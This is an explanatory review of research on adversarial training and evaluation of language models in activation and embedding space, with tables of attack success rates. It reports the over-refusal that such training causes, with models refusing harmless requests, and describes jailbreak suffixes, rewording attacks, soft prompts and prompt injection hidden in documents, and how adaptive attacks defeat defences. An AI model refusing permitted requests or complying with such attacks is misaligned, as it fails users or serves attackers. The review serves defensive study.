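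Computation has become less of an obstacle to perturbing edges directly, which weakens another argument for perturbing hidden vectors instead. The attack by Gosch and colleagues considers only a block of edges at a time, so they could train on a citation graph of about 170,000 papers with less than 20 gigabytes of memory, at about ten seconds per pass through the data. An earlier method that considered every possible edge at once would have needed several terabytes.

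## Does training on perturbed activations protect language models against adversarial prompts?

Training on perturbed activations makes language models much harder to fool with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens added to the end of a request. It protects them less reliably against requests that an attacker has reworded, and it often makes them refuse harmless questions. Adding real text attacks to the training has considerably improved protection against rewording.

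### Why searching for prompts is slow

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, so repeating the search throughout adversarial training takes a great deal of compute.

R2D2, an early method that trained a model on adversarial suffixes, took 16 hours on eight GPUs for a model with 7 billion parameters. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) put R2D2's cost at $192, compared with $20 for a method that perturbs embeddings. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) estimate that even the fastest gradient-based searches for text need about one GPU-minute per example. At that rate, the attacks alone would take about 319 GPU-hours for one pass through their 19,157 training examples.

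In 2024, researchers proposed two substitutes that need less computation because they use a few steps of projected gradient descent instead of a search through text. Xhonneux and colleagues introduced continuous adversarial training for language models, a method that perturbs the token embeddings. Casper and colleagues, and then Sheshadri and colleagues, developed latent adversarial training.

### Desired and undesired answers

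A classifier has one correct label, but a language model can refuse a harmful request, or comply with it, in countless ways. The training data therefore pair each harmful request *x* with a desired completion *y*⁺, usually a refusal, and an undesired completion *y*⁻, which begins to comply. If *e*(*x*) is the sequence of token embeddings, the adversary solves

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\log p_\theta\big(y^{-}\mid e(x)+\delta\big)$$

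and training solves

$$\min_\theta\;-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^{+}\mid e(x)+\delta^{*})}{p_\theta(y^{-}\mid e(x)+\delta^{*})}\right]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big].$$

The adversary makes the harmful completion as likely as it can. Training then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful completion less likely under the same perturbation. The last term uses ordinary questions *u* and answers *v* to keep the model useful, and α sets the balance between the two goals.

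The radius limits each token's perturbation separately, whereas Miyato and colleagues set one limit for the whole text. With a radius of 0.05, the total perturbation of a 20-token request can have a norm of up to 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22.

The ratio in the loss has no natural stopping point. Halving the probability of the harmful completion lowers the loss by 0.69α, whether that probability was one in ten or one in a billion. Training can therefore keep suppressing an answer that the model would almost never give, at the expense of its other behavior. Xhonneux and colleagues used a cut-off on the loss to limit this.

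Latent adversarial training replaces *e*(*x*) with the hidden activations *h* at some layer. In the targeted version by Sheshadri and colleagues, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, the adversary chooses a direction *r* and moves the activations a fixed distance along it:

$$h' = h+\varepsilon\,\frac{r}{\|r\|_2},\qquad r^{*}=\arg\max_r\;\log p_\theta(y^{-}\mid x,h').$$

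Dékány and colleagues later tested two of the early models, both publicly released, on 40 harmful requests. Continuous training had cut the success rate of GCG, a suffix attack, from 85% to 5% on Zephyr-7B, and latent training had cut it from 47.5% to zero on Llama-3-8B. But when they tried several kinds of attack on each request, at least one succeeded for 70% of requests on the trained Zephyr model and 40% on the trained Llama model.

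### A theory for a much simpler model

It isn't obvious why training on embeddings that match no token should protect a model against altered prompts. Fu and Wang offer an explanation based on in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt.

Their prompts contain numbers instead of words. Each has *N* examples of a linear rule, *y* = *w*·*x*, followed by a new *x* whose *y* the model must predict. The rule *w* changes from prompt to prompt. The model is a single attention layer without the usual softmax, and a matrix *W* first turns each *x* into an embedding *Wx*. In training, the adversary can move every embedded example by up to ε. In the test, the attacker moves the last *M* of the original examples by up to ρ, as a stand-in for an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang prove that

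$$\text{worst-case error}\;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the trained matrix *W*, σ_min is the smallest of them, and *O* hides constant factors. Because ε is in the denominator, a larger radius in the embedding space gives a lower bound on the error under an attack on the inputs. If *W* has a single singular value of 1, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the fraction, and raising it to 2 divides it by 17.

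This holds only if the singular values stay the same. If training makes the embeddings ten times larger, the fraction at ε = 1 is 10,000/10,001 of its value without adversarial training, so almost all the benefit disappears. Miyato and colleagues normalised word embeddings to prevent this growth. The theorem doesn't rule it out, because it takes the trained singular values as given.

The constant at the end of the bound also matters because it allows for the error of a model that always predicts zero, which is perfectly stable but useless. For a fixed *W*, the trained model's prediction, as given by the formula, shrinks towards zero as ε grows, regardless of the examples in the prompt.

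The result depends on several assumptions. The inputs follow a normal distribution, training starts from a special set of weights, and the embedding has no more dimensions than the input. Fu and Wang also minimise an upper bound on the adversarial loss, which is easier than minimising the loss itself. Most importantly, the attacker can only shift existing examples by at most ρ. A linear embedding stretches such a shift by at most its largest singular value, σ_max, so a ball of radius σ_max × ρ around the original embedding contains every embedding the attacker can reach. With real text, an attacker can add tokens or rewrite the whole request, with no guarantee that the result stays near the original embeddings. The theory explains how protection could carry over from embeddings to inputs, but it assumes that such a ball contains the effects of every attack, which is in doubt for language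 models.

### Evening out the embedding matrix

The bound is lowest when no singular value is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of the singular values and trained six language models with and without it, at a radius of 0.05. The table shows how often GCG succeeded and how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model:

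| Model | GCG, original | GCG, continuous | GCG, with penalty | Preferred, original | Preferred, continuous | Preferred, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
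| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Continuous training lowered the attack success rate on every model and took under 17 minutes per model. But it also made the models' answers worse, drastically so for Mistral-7B, which makes a low attack success rate less meaningful.

Vicuna and Mistral kept more of their usefulness with the penalty than without it, but Llama-3.1-8B kept less. Fu and Wang also lowered the weight on the adversarial loss, from 0.5 without the penalty to 0.1 with it. A lower weight should preserve usefulness on its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the singular values.

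### What embedding perturbations missed

A reworded request may lie far outside the ball around the original. MixAT, the method of Dékány and colleagues, therefore moves the centre of the ball. It first rewords the harmful request, using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and then perturbs the embeddings of the new text:

$$\{\,e(x')+\delta\;:\;x'\text{ is a rewording of }x,\;\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

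By default, half of the training batches use reworded requests and half use the originals, with perturbations in both cases.

The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B. PAP uses the same family of rewordings as the training, while PAIR is a rewording attack that the models did not train on. The last column shows how many of 250 harmless requests each model answered.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
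|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Reworded text | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Both, in separate batches | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on perturbed embeddings stopped most suffix attacks but left the model open to rewording, while training on reworded text did the reverse. On Llama-3-8B, continuous training gave no protection against PAIR, which succeeded for 70.0% of requests, compared with 67.5% on the original model.

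Training on reworded text and perturbations in separate batches accounts for most of MixAT's advantage on Zephyr. Perturbing the reworded text itself lowered the share of requests for which at least one attack worked from 22.5% with separate batches to 15.0%, a difference of three requests out of 40. The share fell more on Llama-3-8B, from 37.5% to 25.0%. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, at least one attack worked for 7.5% of requests after MixAT, compared with 82.5% after continuous training.

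Fu and Wang had found more protection against PAIR, with continuous training cutting its success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 46.2% to 15.2%. Dékány and colleagues probably ran a stronger version of the attack, since it succeeded for 67.5% of requests on the original Llama-3-8B, while Fu and Wang's version succeeded in 41.8% of attempts on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

MixAT is also cheap. Training Zephyr with it cost about $11, compared with $20 for continuous training, because MixAT used 300 steps instead of 760, though each step took about 1.5 times as long. Replacing a tenth of the examples with GCG suffixes raised the training time on one GPU from about two hours to 16, even though the search for suffixes was much shorter than a real attacker would run.

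The attacks used in training have to be updated as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks in advance on the original Llama-3-8B, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25.0% to 52.5%.

### Why SecPO went back to text

In a prompt injection attack, the user is honest, but someone else has hidden instructions in a document, email or web page that the model reads. To train models to ignore such instructions, Chen, Peng and colleagues first tried continuous perturbations, because these were faster than searching for adversarial text.

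They began with a method that trains on fixed text attacks. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that makes a model favour a desired response over a rejected one. For the continuous version, they added ten adjustable vectors to each injected text and optimised them for five or ten steps. They tried placing the vectors at scattered points in the text, between two sentences, or at the end. Unlike the embedding methods above, this adds new vectors instead of moving existing ones.

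None of the six configurations beat the fixed text attacks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training | Successful injections | Science and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Instruction following (AlpacaEval2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% | 23.7% |
| Fixed text attacks | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% | 24.0% |
| Scattered, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% | 18.3% |
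| Scattered, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% | 17.2% |
| Between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% | 18.4% |
| Between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% | 16.9% |
| At the end, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| At the end, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% | 17.0% |

More steps improved security for each placement but made the model less capable. Chen, Peng and colleagues give two reasons for returning to text: the continuous versions didn't improve on fixed text attacks, and real attackers supply text rather than arbitrary embeddings.

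However, the evidence on security is weaker than the evidence on lost capability, because the security test used only six fixed attacks on each example. The model trained on fixed text attacks seems secure only against attacks of that sort. When an adaptive attacker had up to 800 attempts per example, the success rate against that model rose from 1.8% to 89.1%. Chen, Peng and colleagues don't report an adaptive attack on the continuous versions, so those might have resisted one better or worse.

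They eventually searched for stronger text attacks during training. Another language model proposes injections, a third model scores them, and the search tries 240 for each example. With the same DPO loss, this cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 89.1% to 29.2%. A new loss cut it further, to 12.3%. DPO keeps the trained model close to the original one, which follows injected instructions. The new loss instead compares the trained model's responses with the original's responses when there is no injection. Average scores on six tests of usefulness hardly changed.

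This training took 18 hours on 16 GPUs (288 GPU-hours), plus calls to commercial models. The attacks it produced can be reused, and training the larger Qwen3.6-27B on the saved attacks took 7 hours on eight GPUs. With both the saved attacks and the new loss, adaptive attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% after training on fixed attacks. Saved attacks worked much less well for MixAT, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell why.

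### Making latent training cheaper

Perturbing activations takes less computation than searching for text, but He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that an eight-step search for perturbations still accounts for about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. They reduced the computation in two ways, using language models they had turned into classifiers.

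To reduce the computation the attack needed, they searched for perturbations on a smaller copy of the model and applied the results to the full one. The copy leaves out the quarter of feed-forward neurons that seem to matter least, judged by each neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss. Leaving out half of the neurons made the perturbations almost useless for training, and GCG still succeeded 89% of the time on Pythia-1.4B after training with them.

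To make the defence cheaper, they froze the model and trained only a small correction to its activations:

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

The rows of *R* pick out a few directions in the activation space. The correction replaces the part of *h* along those directions with *Wh* + *b* and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if *h* is (3, 4), *R* picks out the first entry and *Wh* + *b* is 1, the corrected activation is (1, 4).

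These are the success rates of GCG on classifiers of IMDB film reviews, with the computation per training step in trillions of operations:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B | Computation, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 97% | – |
| Text suffixes (R2D2) | 58% | 35% | 19% | 3,750 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8% | 35% | 19% | 185 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2% | 10% | 14% | 167 |
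| Low-rank version | 15% | 26% | 33% | 140 |

The low-rank version used 29.6% less computation than ordinary latent training on average and trained only about 0.01% as many parameters, but it was less robust on all three models. Ordinary latent training did better against these real suffixes than R2D2, and on Llama it used less than a twentieth of the computation. R2D2 might improve with longer training, but these results are good evidence that perturbing activations can protect against changes to the text, at least for classifiers under suffix attacks.

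He and colleagues also found that the correction has to cover enough of the text. Their classifiers read the answer from the last token, but correcting that token alone is not enough, because in the next layer it takes in information from earlier tokens through attention. If half of its attention goes to suffix tokens that have all shifted by 1 in the same direction, its output shifts by about 0.5, even after a perfect correction at the last position. Widening the correction from one token to 20 cut GCG's success rate on Pythia from 61% to 26%. Corrections in the last layers worked poorly, probably because the perturbation had already spread.

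### Many directions instead of one harmful answer

Latent training can also teach a model to resist too narrow a range of attacks. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that the targeted version always pushes the model towards a fixed harmful completion. Other versions remove a single direction associated with refusal, which mostly produces plain compliance. Real attacks also get harmful answers as code, role-play or text in another language.

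The method chooses its perturbations without a target answer. It adds 64 different vectors, one at a time, to the activations at layer 10 and measures the shift each one causes in the activations at layer 20. The adversary maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix *C* = [*c*₁, …, *c*₆₄], where *c*ₖ is the average shift that vector *k* causes across several harmful requests. This rewards shifts that are large and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all 64 perturbations and to answer harmless ones as before.

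The search matters because random vectors are diverse but mostly harmless. In one run, the share of the model's outputs that were harmful rose from 17% to 72% after two updates.

Chen, Wang and colleagues scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which rates how far a response provides the harmful help requested. Lower scores are better, as are lower rates of refusing harmless requests:

| Model and training | GCG | Rewording (TAP) | Requests disguised as code | Harmless requests refused |
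|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 49.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, targeted | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, target-free | 1.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 29.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, targeted | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, target-free | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.3 | 65.5 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B, targeted | 9.7 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
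| Mistral-7B, target-free | 3.2 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

Targeted training barely helped against requests disguised as code, which supports the criticism that it is too narrow. Target-free training lowered scores on these requests by roughly two-thirds, although the adversary was given no information about code.

Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the diversity of the vectors rather than their number. They report that the 64 most different vectors from a set of 512 protected a model as well as all 512 did. But they didn't try 64 similar vectors, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

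Finding 64 perturbations together takes about as long as finding one for a fixed target, but it needs roughly 64 times as much memory for activations. The researchers also acknowledge that their method, like earlier ones, adds a vector and so explores only straight lines near the original activations, while the activations that real attacks produce probably lie on a complicated curved surface. Searching more directions covers more of the neighbourhood but may still miss some activations that real inputs can produce.

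### How much usefulness do the models lose?

Over-refusal is the most consistent drawback of these methods. Dékány and colleagues found that the share of harmless requests that Qwen2.5-32B answered fell from 98.8% to 42.0% after continuous training and to 47.2% after MixAT. After training on reworded text alone, it was 92.0%. The embedding perturbations therefore seem to cause most of the over-refusal, although the model trained only on text was also far easier to attack.

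Standard tests can miss over-refusal. The same continuous training lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, only from 81.1% to 79.7%, but MMLU questions don't resemble harmful requests, so the model is unlikely to refuse them. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested over-refusal directly, but they also trained on 1,000 other prompts from the same benchmark, so their model may refuse unfamiliar kinds of harmless requests more often than it did in their test.

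The training settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Dékány and colleagues retrained Zephyr-7B with two versions of latent adversarial training. The first model still answered 93.2% of harmless requests, but at least one attack worked for 97.5% of harmful ones. The second lowered this attack success rate to 52.5% but answered only 38.4% of harmless requests.

Developers can adjust the balance between robustness and helpfulness after training. MixAT stores its changes in a small set of added weights, and scaling these down makes the model both more helpful and easier to attack. Dékány and colleagues found that scales between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of helpfulness.

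Another option is to adjust the activations while the model is running, without retraining it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper compares this method with latent adversarial training on four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about equally safe, but latent adversarial training made the model markedly less useful. On the other three, latent adversarial training was safer, though it used about twice as much training data.

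## Can attacks on representations measure a model's robustness?

Researchers also attack representations to evaluate models after training. The result is useful if it predicts how robust a model is to changes in its inputs, or at least ranks models in the same order as real attacks would. Embedding attacks rank small language models fairly well. But their success also depends on how each model encodes its inputs, and once they succeed against every model, their results don't distinguish between the models.

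### The same function with a different representation

Gupta and colleagues asked whether an attack computed on one model still works on another, which researchers call transfer. Their simplest case is a pair of networks that give the same output for every input. One network computes *w*·*h*(*x*), where the representation *h*(*x*) has *H* entries. The other transforms the representation with an invertible matrix *Q* and adjusts its weights to compensate:

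$$\tilde h(x)=Q^{-1}h(x),\quad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \tilde w\cdot\tilde h(x)=w^{\top}QQ^{-1}h(x)=w\cdot h(x)$$

Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both networks. But adding a vector *r* to the representation changes the original network's output by *w*·*r* and the transformed network's output by *w*·(*Qr*). These changes are equal for every *r* only if *Q*ᵀ*w* = *w*, meaning that the two networks use the same weights.

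As before, the strongest perturbation *r* against the original network points in the direction of *w*. If *Q* is a rotation, the share of its effect that carries over to the transformed network is

$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qr)}{w\cdot r}=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|_2^2}=\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between *w* and *Qw*. In the earlier example, *w* was (3, 4) and *r* was (0.6, 0.8), which raised the output by 5. If *Q* is a quarter turn anticlockwise, the transformed network has the weights (4, −3). The same *r* then changes its output by 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8, which is zero.

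If *Q* is a random rotation, *Qw* points in a random direction, and *R* behaves like one entry of a random vector of length 1. The squares of all *H* entries add up to 1, so *R*² averages 1/*H*. *R* is negative half the time, in which case the perturbation pushes the transformed network's output the wrong way for the attacker. Its average size is

$$\mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For 4,096 dimensions, the width of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Gupta and colleagues tested, this is about 1.2%. They also prove that

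$$\Pr\big(|R|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

so with 4,096 dimensions, the chance that *R* is even 10% in either direction is below three in a billion. Real networks differ by more than a random rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so they also tested transfer experimentally.

### Which attacks transferred between real models?

They trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. For 20 images of one class, they searched for a single perturbation that would make the networks classify these images as a particular other class. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to one of four hidden layers, and ran the search on up to seven networks at once.

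Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks left out of the search as on those used in it. Perturbations of hidden layers mostly failed on the left-out networks, although some at the earliest layer had a limited effect. Larger perturbations did more damage to the networks used in the search but didn't transfer better, and searching on more networks didn't improve transfer either.

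Gupta and colleagues attacked language models with soft prompts, which were optimised sequences of 80 vectors placed before a harmful request. The vectors did not have to match any tokens. They tested eight models, grouped by the number of dimensions in their representations. Soft prompts that made one model comply almost never worked on the others in its group. However, the search's success varied widely from run to run, even on the model under attack.

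Soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only by up to 800 steps of fine-tuning. When two of these versions were given the same text, their representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9. For separately developed models, it was below 0.05. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how each model arranges a set of texts relative to one another, and it doesn't change when a representation is rotated. Some pairs of separately developed models scored as high as 0.99 on CKA. This fits the rotation argument, since two models could arrange texts in much the same way but along different axes.

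The results for vision-language models, which take images as well as text, are harder to interpret. In earlier studies, images optimised to make one model comply with harmful requests did not work on others. Gupta and colleagues found that adversarial text suffixes could transfer among 16 of these models, with success rates from 0 to 100% on models not used in the search.

They explain the difference by comparing an image to a perturbation of the language model's activations. Each vision-language model learns its own projector, which turns the image into vectors for the language model. The attacks did transfer when they optimised the projector's output vectors. The explanation is plausible, but an image is also an input, and an outsider can change it as easily as text. Some input-space attacks therefore fail to transfer too, and similar processing inside the models seems to matter more than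 where the attacker makes the change.

### Attacking each model separately

An evaluator with access to every model can compute a new attack for each one, so poor transfer alone doesn't make the measure unreliable. The strongest attack on the transformed network raises the network's output by ε times the length of its weight vector. A rotation doesn't change that length, so both networks get the same score.

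Other transformations do change the score. Suppose *Q* doubles the first entry of a vector and leaves the second alone. The weights (3, 4) become (6, 4), which has length 7.2, so a perturbation of length 1 now raises the output by up to 7.2 instead of 5. The two networks still give the same output for every input, so they are equally robust to an attacker who can change only the input. A representation-space score therefore depends on how a model encodes its inputs as well as on the outputs it gives. Dividing by the average length of the representations corrects for a uniform change of scale, but not for a stretch in one direction.

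Mehra and colleagues use a different unit, the typical distance from a training example to the nearest misclassified point in the representation space. In the two-entry example, this removes the effect of the stretch. If the model makes a mistake when the output falls below zero, an example with an output of 10 is 2 away from an error in the original network and about 1.4 away in the transformed one, but both distances count as 1 in the new unit.

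But this unit also hides whether one model's errors are easier to reach than another's, which an evaluator may want to measure. By construction, an adversary can reduce any model's accuracy to zero at a distance of 1.

### What do real attacks do inside a network?

Perturbing a layer is a better stand-in for a real attack if real attacks change that layer in a similar way. Researchers disagree about how attacks on the input affect a model's layers.

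A 2024 workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, examined 152-layer image classifiers fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. When a perturbed image fooled the whole network, the early and intermediate layers still mostly represented the original class. Attacks on one intermediate layer had little effect on the class that earlier or later layers represented.

Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) had found nearly the opposite in *LAFEAT*. They trained a small classifier on the activations of one intermediate layer, then changed the pixels to raise that classifier's loss. In an ordinary image classifier, an attack aimed at the 17th convolutional layer changed activations throughout the network. The changes grew in deeper layers, and the final answer was wrong. They also attacked seven published defences this way, and attacks aimed at early layers often affected the output.

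Both studies used CIFAR-10, but their networks and attacks differed, which may explain the conflict. The defended networks were trained to resist attacks on the final output, so they may still have had weaknesses in earlier layers, but that can't explain the result for the ordinary network.

*LAFEAT* suggests a safer way to use representations in an evaluation. Yu and colleagues used hidden activations to guide the search but changed only the pixels, so every successful attack was a real image. Their full method matched the best attack on a public leaderboard for one well-known defence. A standard attack on the output alone can therefore overestimate robustness, and information from hidden layers can correct this without introducing vectors that no image produces.

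Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, measured something else: how far adversarial examples stray from the region that ordinary data occupy. A layer may have thousands of dimensions, but its representations of ordinary data usually vary along far fewer, and this smaller number is the layer's intrinsic dimension. The researchers find the main directions of variation and measure how much of a vector lies outside them:

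$$e(h)=h-UU^{\top}h$$

The columns of *U* are the main directions, each of length 1. If ordinary representations vary only along the first two of three axes, the vector (1, 2, 0.5) has an error of length 0.5. A vector with a large error is called "off-manifold".

Adversarial examples were more off-manifold in later layers of BERT and RoBERTa, but most off-manifold in the early layers of three image models and three text-generating language models. A perturbation of the first layer may therefore resemble a real attack in one kind of model but not in another. An attacker may still be able to produce an off-manifold vector, because an adversarial input may itself differ from ordinary data.

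These measurements may be consistent with the workshop paper, because an adversarial image can push an early representation away from ordinary data along directions that have little to do with its class. They are also consistent with the growing differences that Yu and colleagues saw in deeper layers, because a representation can move a long way and stay on the manifold if it ends up where images of another class normally lie. To imitate real attacks, an evaluator therefore has to match the direction of the change as well as its size.

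### Are representations more fragile than inputs?

Mehra and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on handwritten digits, perturbing the input pixels in one attack and the representations in another. They compared the resulting losses with a certificate, which estimates the highest average loss that any shift of the data within a given distance in representation space could cause. Both attacks caused far less loss than the certificate's estimate.

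One reason is that their attacks, unlike the certificate, moved every example by the same distance. Unreachable vectors probably explain little of the gap, as their check on rotated digits suggests. An attack on representations can therefore underestimate the worst case too.

Distance alone was also a poor predictor of how much performance actually dropped. The classifier, trained on digits rotated by 0 and 15 degrees, had a loss of 0.26 on digits rotated by 30 degrees, while the certified limit at that distance was 1.87. Another model, trained on drawings, had accuracies ranging from 75% to 90% on sets of unfamiliar images that were all about equally far from the training data.

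Zhang, Abdi and Restuccia (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Latent Representations of Neural Networks*, make the stronger claim that representations are always more robust than inputs at equal "information distortion". They study networks split between two devices, where a phone runs the early layers and sends the representation to a server. Someone who intercepts the transmission could alter the representation directly, so representation-space attacks are a practical threat in this setting.

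Their proof uses mutual information, written *I*, which here measures how much a signal reveals about the correct label *Y*. Let *X* be the clean input, *X*′ an attacked input and *T*′ its representation, and let *T*ₐ be a representation that the attacker has altered directly. They define distortion as the information about the label that is lost between the input and the representation, and set it equal for the two attacks:

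$$I(X';Y)-I(T';Y)=I(X;Y)-I(T_a;Y)$$

An attacked input can't contain more information about the label than the clean one, so *I*(*X*′;*Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*). It follows that the directly altered representation keeps at least as much information about the label as the representation of the attacked input, or *I*(*T*′;*Y*) ≤ *I*(*T*ₐ;*Y*).

The result depends heavily on this definition. Suppose the clean input carries 3 bits about the label, the attacked input carries 2.5, and the attacked input's representation carries 1.5. The distortion is 1 bit, because the definition doesn't count the half bit that the attack removed from the input. A direct attack on the representation with the same distortion leaves 2 bits. The input attack removes more information in total, so it is unsurprising that it does more harm.

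Zhang and colleagues matched the size of the perturbation per entry rather than the information distortion, although pixels and activations have different scales. They ran ten attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a network with an added layer that compresses the representation. Attacks on the representation succeeded less often than attacks on the input in every case, by 57% on average. Most of this gap seems to come from the compression layer. In networks without one, an attack called Triangle worked almost equally well on representations and inputs, with a difference of 0.25%.

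The compressed representations were not robust in absolute terms either. On photographs from five classes, projected gradient descent cut accuracy from 78% to 0.45% while changing each entry by at most 0.01. The attacked representations were also hard to tell from ordinary ones, at least for a detector trained to spot unusual representations. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of them, although it flagged all representations with large random noise.

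### Do embedding attacks rank language models correctly?

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tests this most directly, comparing fast tests with a large set of real prompt attacks on 33 language models. Six attack methods produced a total of 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and a model counted as broken on a request if any of those prompts worked. The six attacks took about 29 minutes per request on one GPU, compared with about five seconds for an embedding attack.

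Models that were easier to break with embedding attacks were generally easier to break with prompt attacks. But asking the harmful question directly, with no attack, better predicted how models ranked under prompt attacks. Across model families, its results had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those of the prompt attacks, compared with at most 0.90 for embedding attacks and for a third test, which supplies the start of a compliant answer.

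Embedding attacks were more useful because their success was more linearly related to the success of the prompt attacks, and because they ranked models better with fewer than 50 requests. Robust models rarely comply with a direct request, so a small sample often gives several of them a score of zero. Embedding attacks succeed more often, so they can still distinguish these models.

Beyer and colleagues show that embedding attacks can predict robustness to prompts, but not that the perturbed embeddings resemble real prompts. Models' responses to direct requests also predict this robustness, so both tests may partly measure a general tendency to refuse. The models were small, and several were checkpoints from fine-tuning the same Llama model. Ranking models by embedding attacks may be less reliable when the models were trained on perturbed embeddings, because they can resist such perturbations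 and remain vulnerable to reworded requests.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar relationship for models trained to suppress harmful knowledge. The study used five input-space attacks and six tampering attacks, which changed activations or weights. The success of the tampering attacks predicted the success of held-out input-space attacks and tended to overestimate it. Tampering is therefore useful as a cautious test, although changing weights gives an evaluator much more power than perturbing activations does.

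### When the attack succeeds against every model

A cautious test is of little use for comparing models if they all fail it. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) found that unrestricted embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods" of defence that it tested. The attacker adjusts the embeddings of a harmful request for 500 steps to make the model begin a harmful answer. Beyer and colleagues may have avoided this problem because their attack was much shorter.

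Easley and Farquhar saw little room to fix this by reducing the perturbation radius, because the successful embeddings already had almost the same length and direction as the originals. They instead limited how many entries of each embedding the attacker could change, and set every gradient entry below a small threshold to zero.

They then compared earlier methods with their own defence, LIRA, and with AdLIRA, a version that adds adversarial training. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Gemma 2 9B. The embedding attacker could change every entry but was subject to the threshold. PEZ also searches with gradients, but it replaces each vector with the nearest real token, so it produces text that an outsider could enter.

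| Defence | Restricted embedding attack | Text attack (PEZ) |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 95.3% | 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | 93.9% | 44.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% |

Both attacks rank the five models in the same order, but the embedding attack greatly understates the benefit of circuit breakers, which change how a model represents harmful requests. Circuit breakers cut the success of the text attack by more than half, yet under the embedding attack they look almost no better than the released model.

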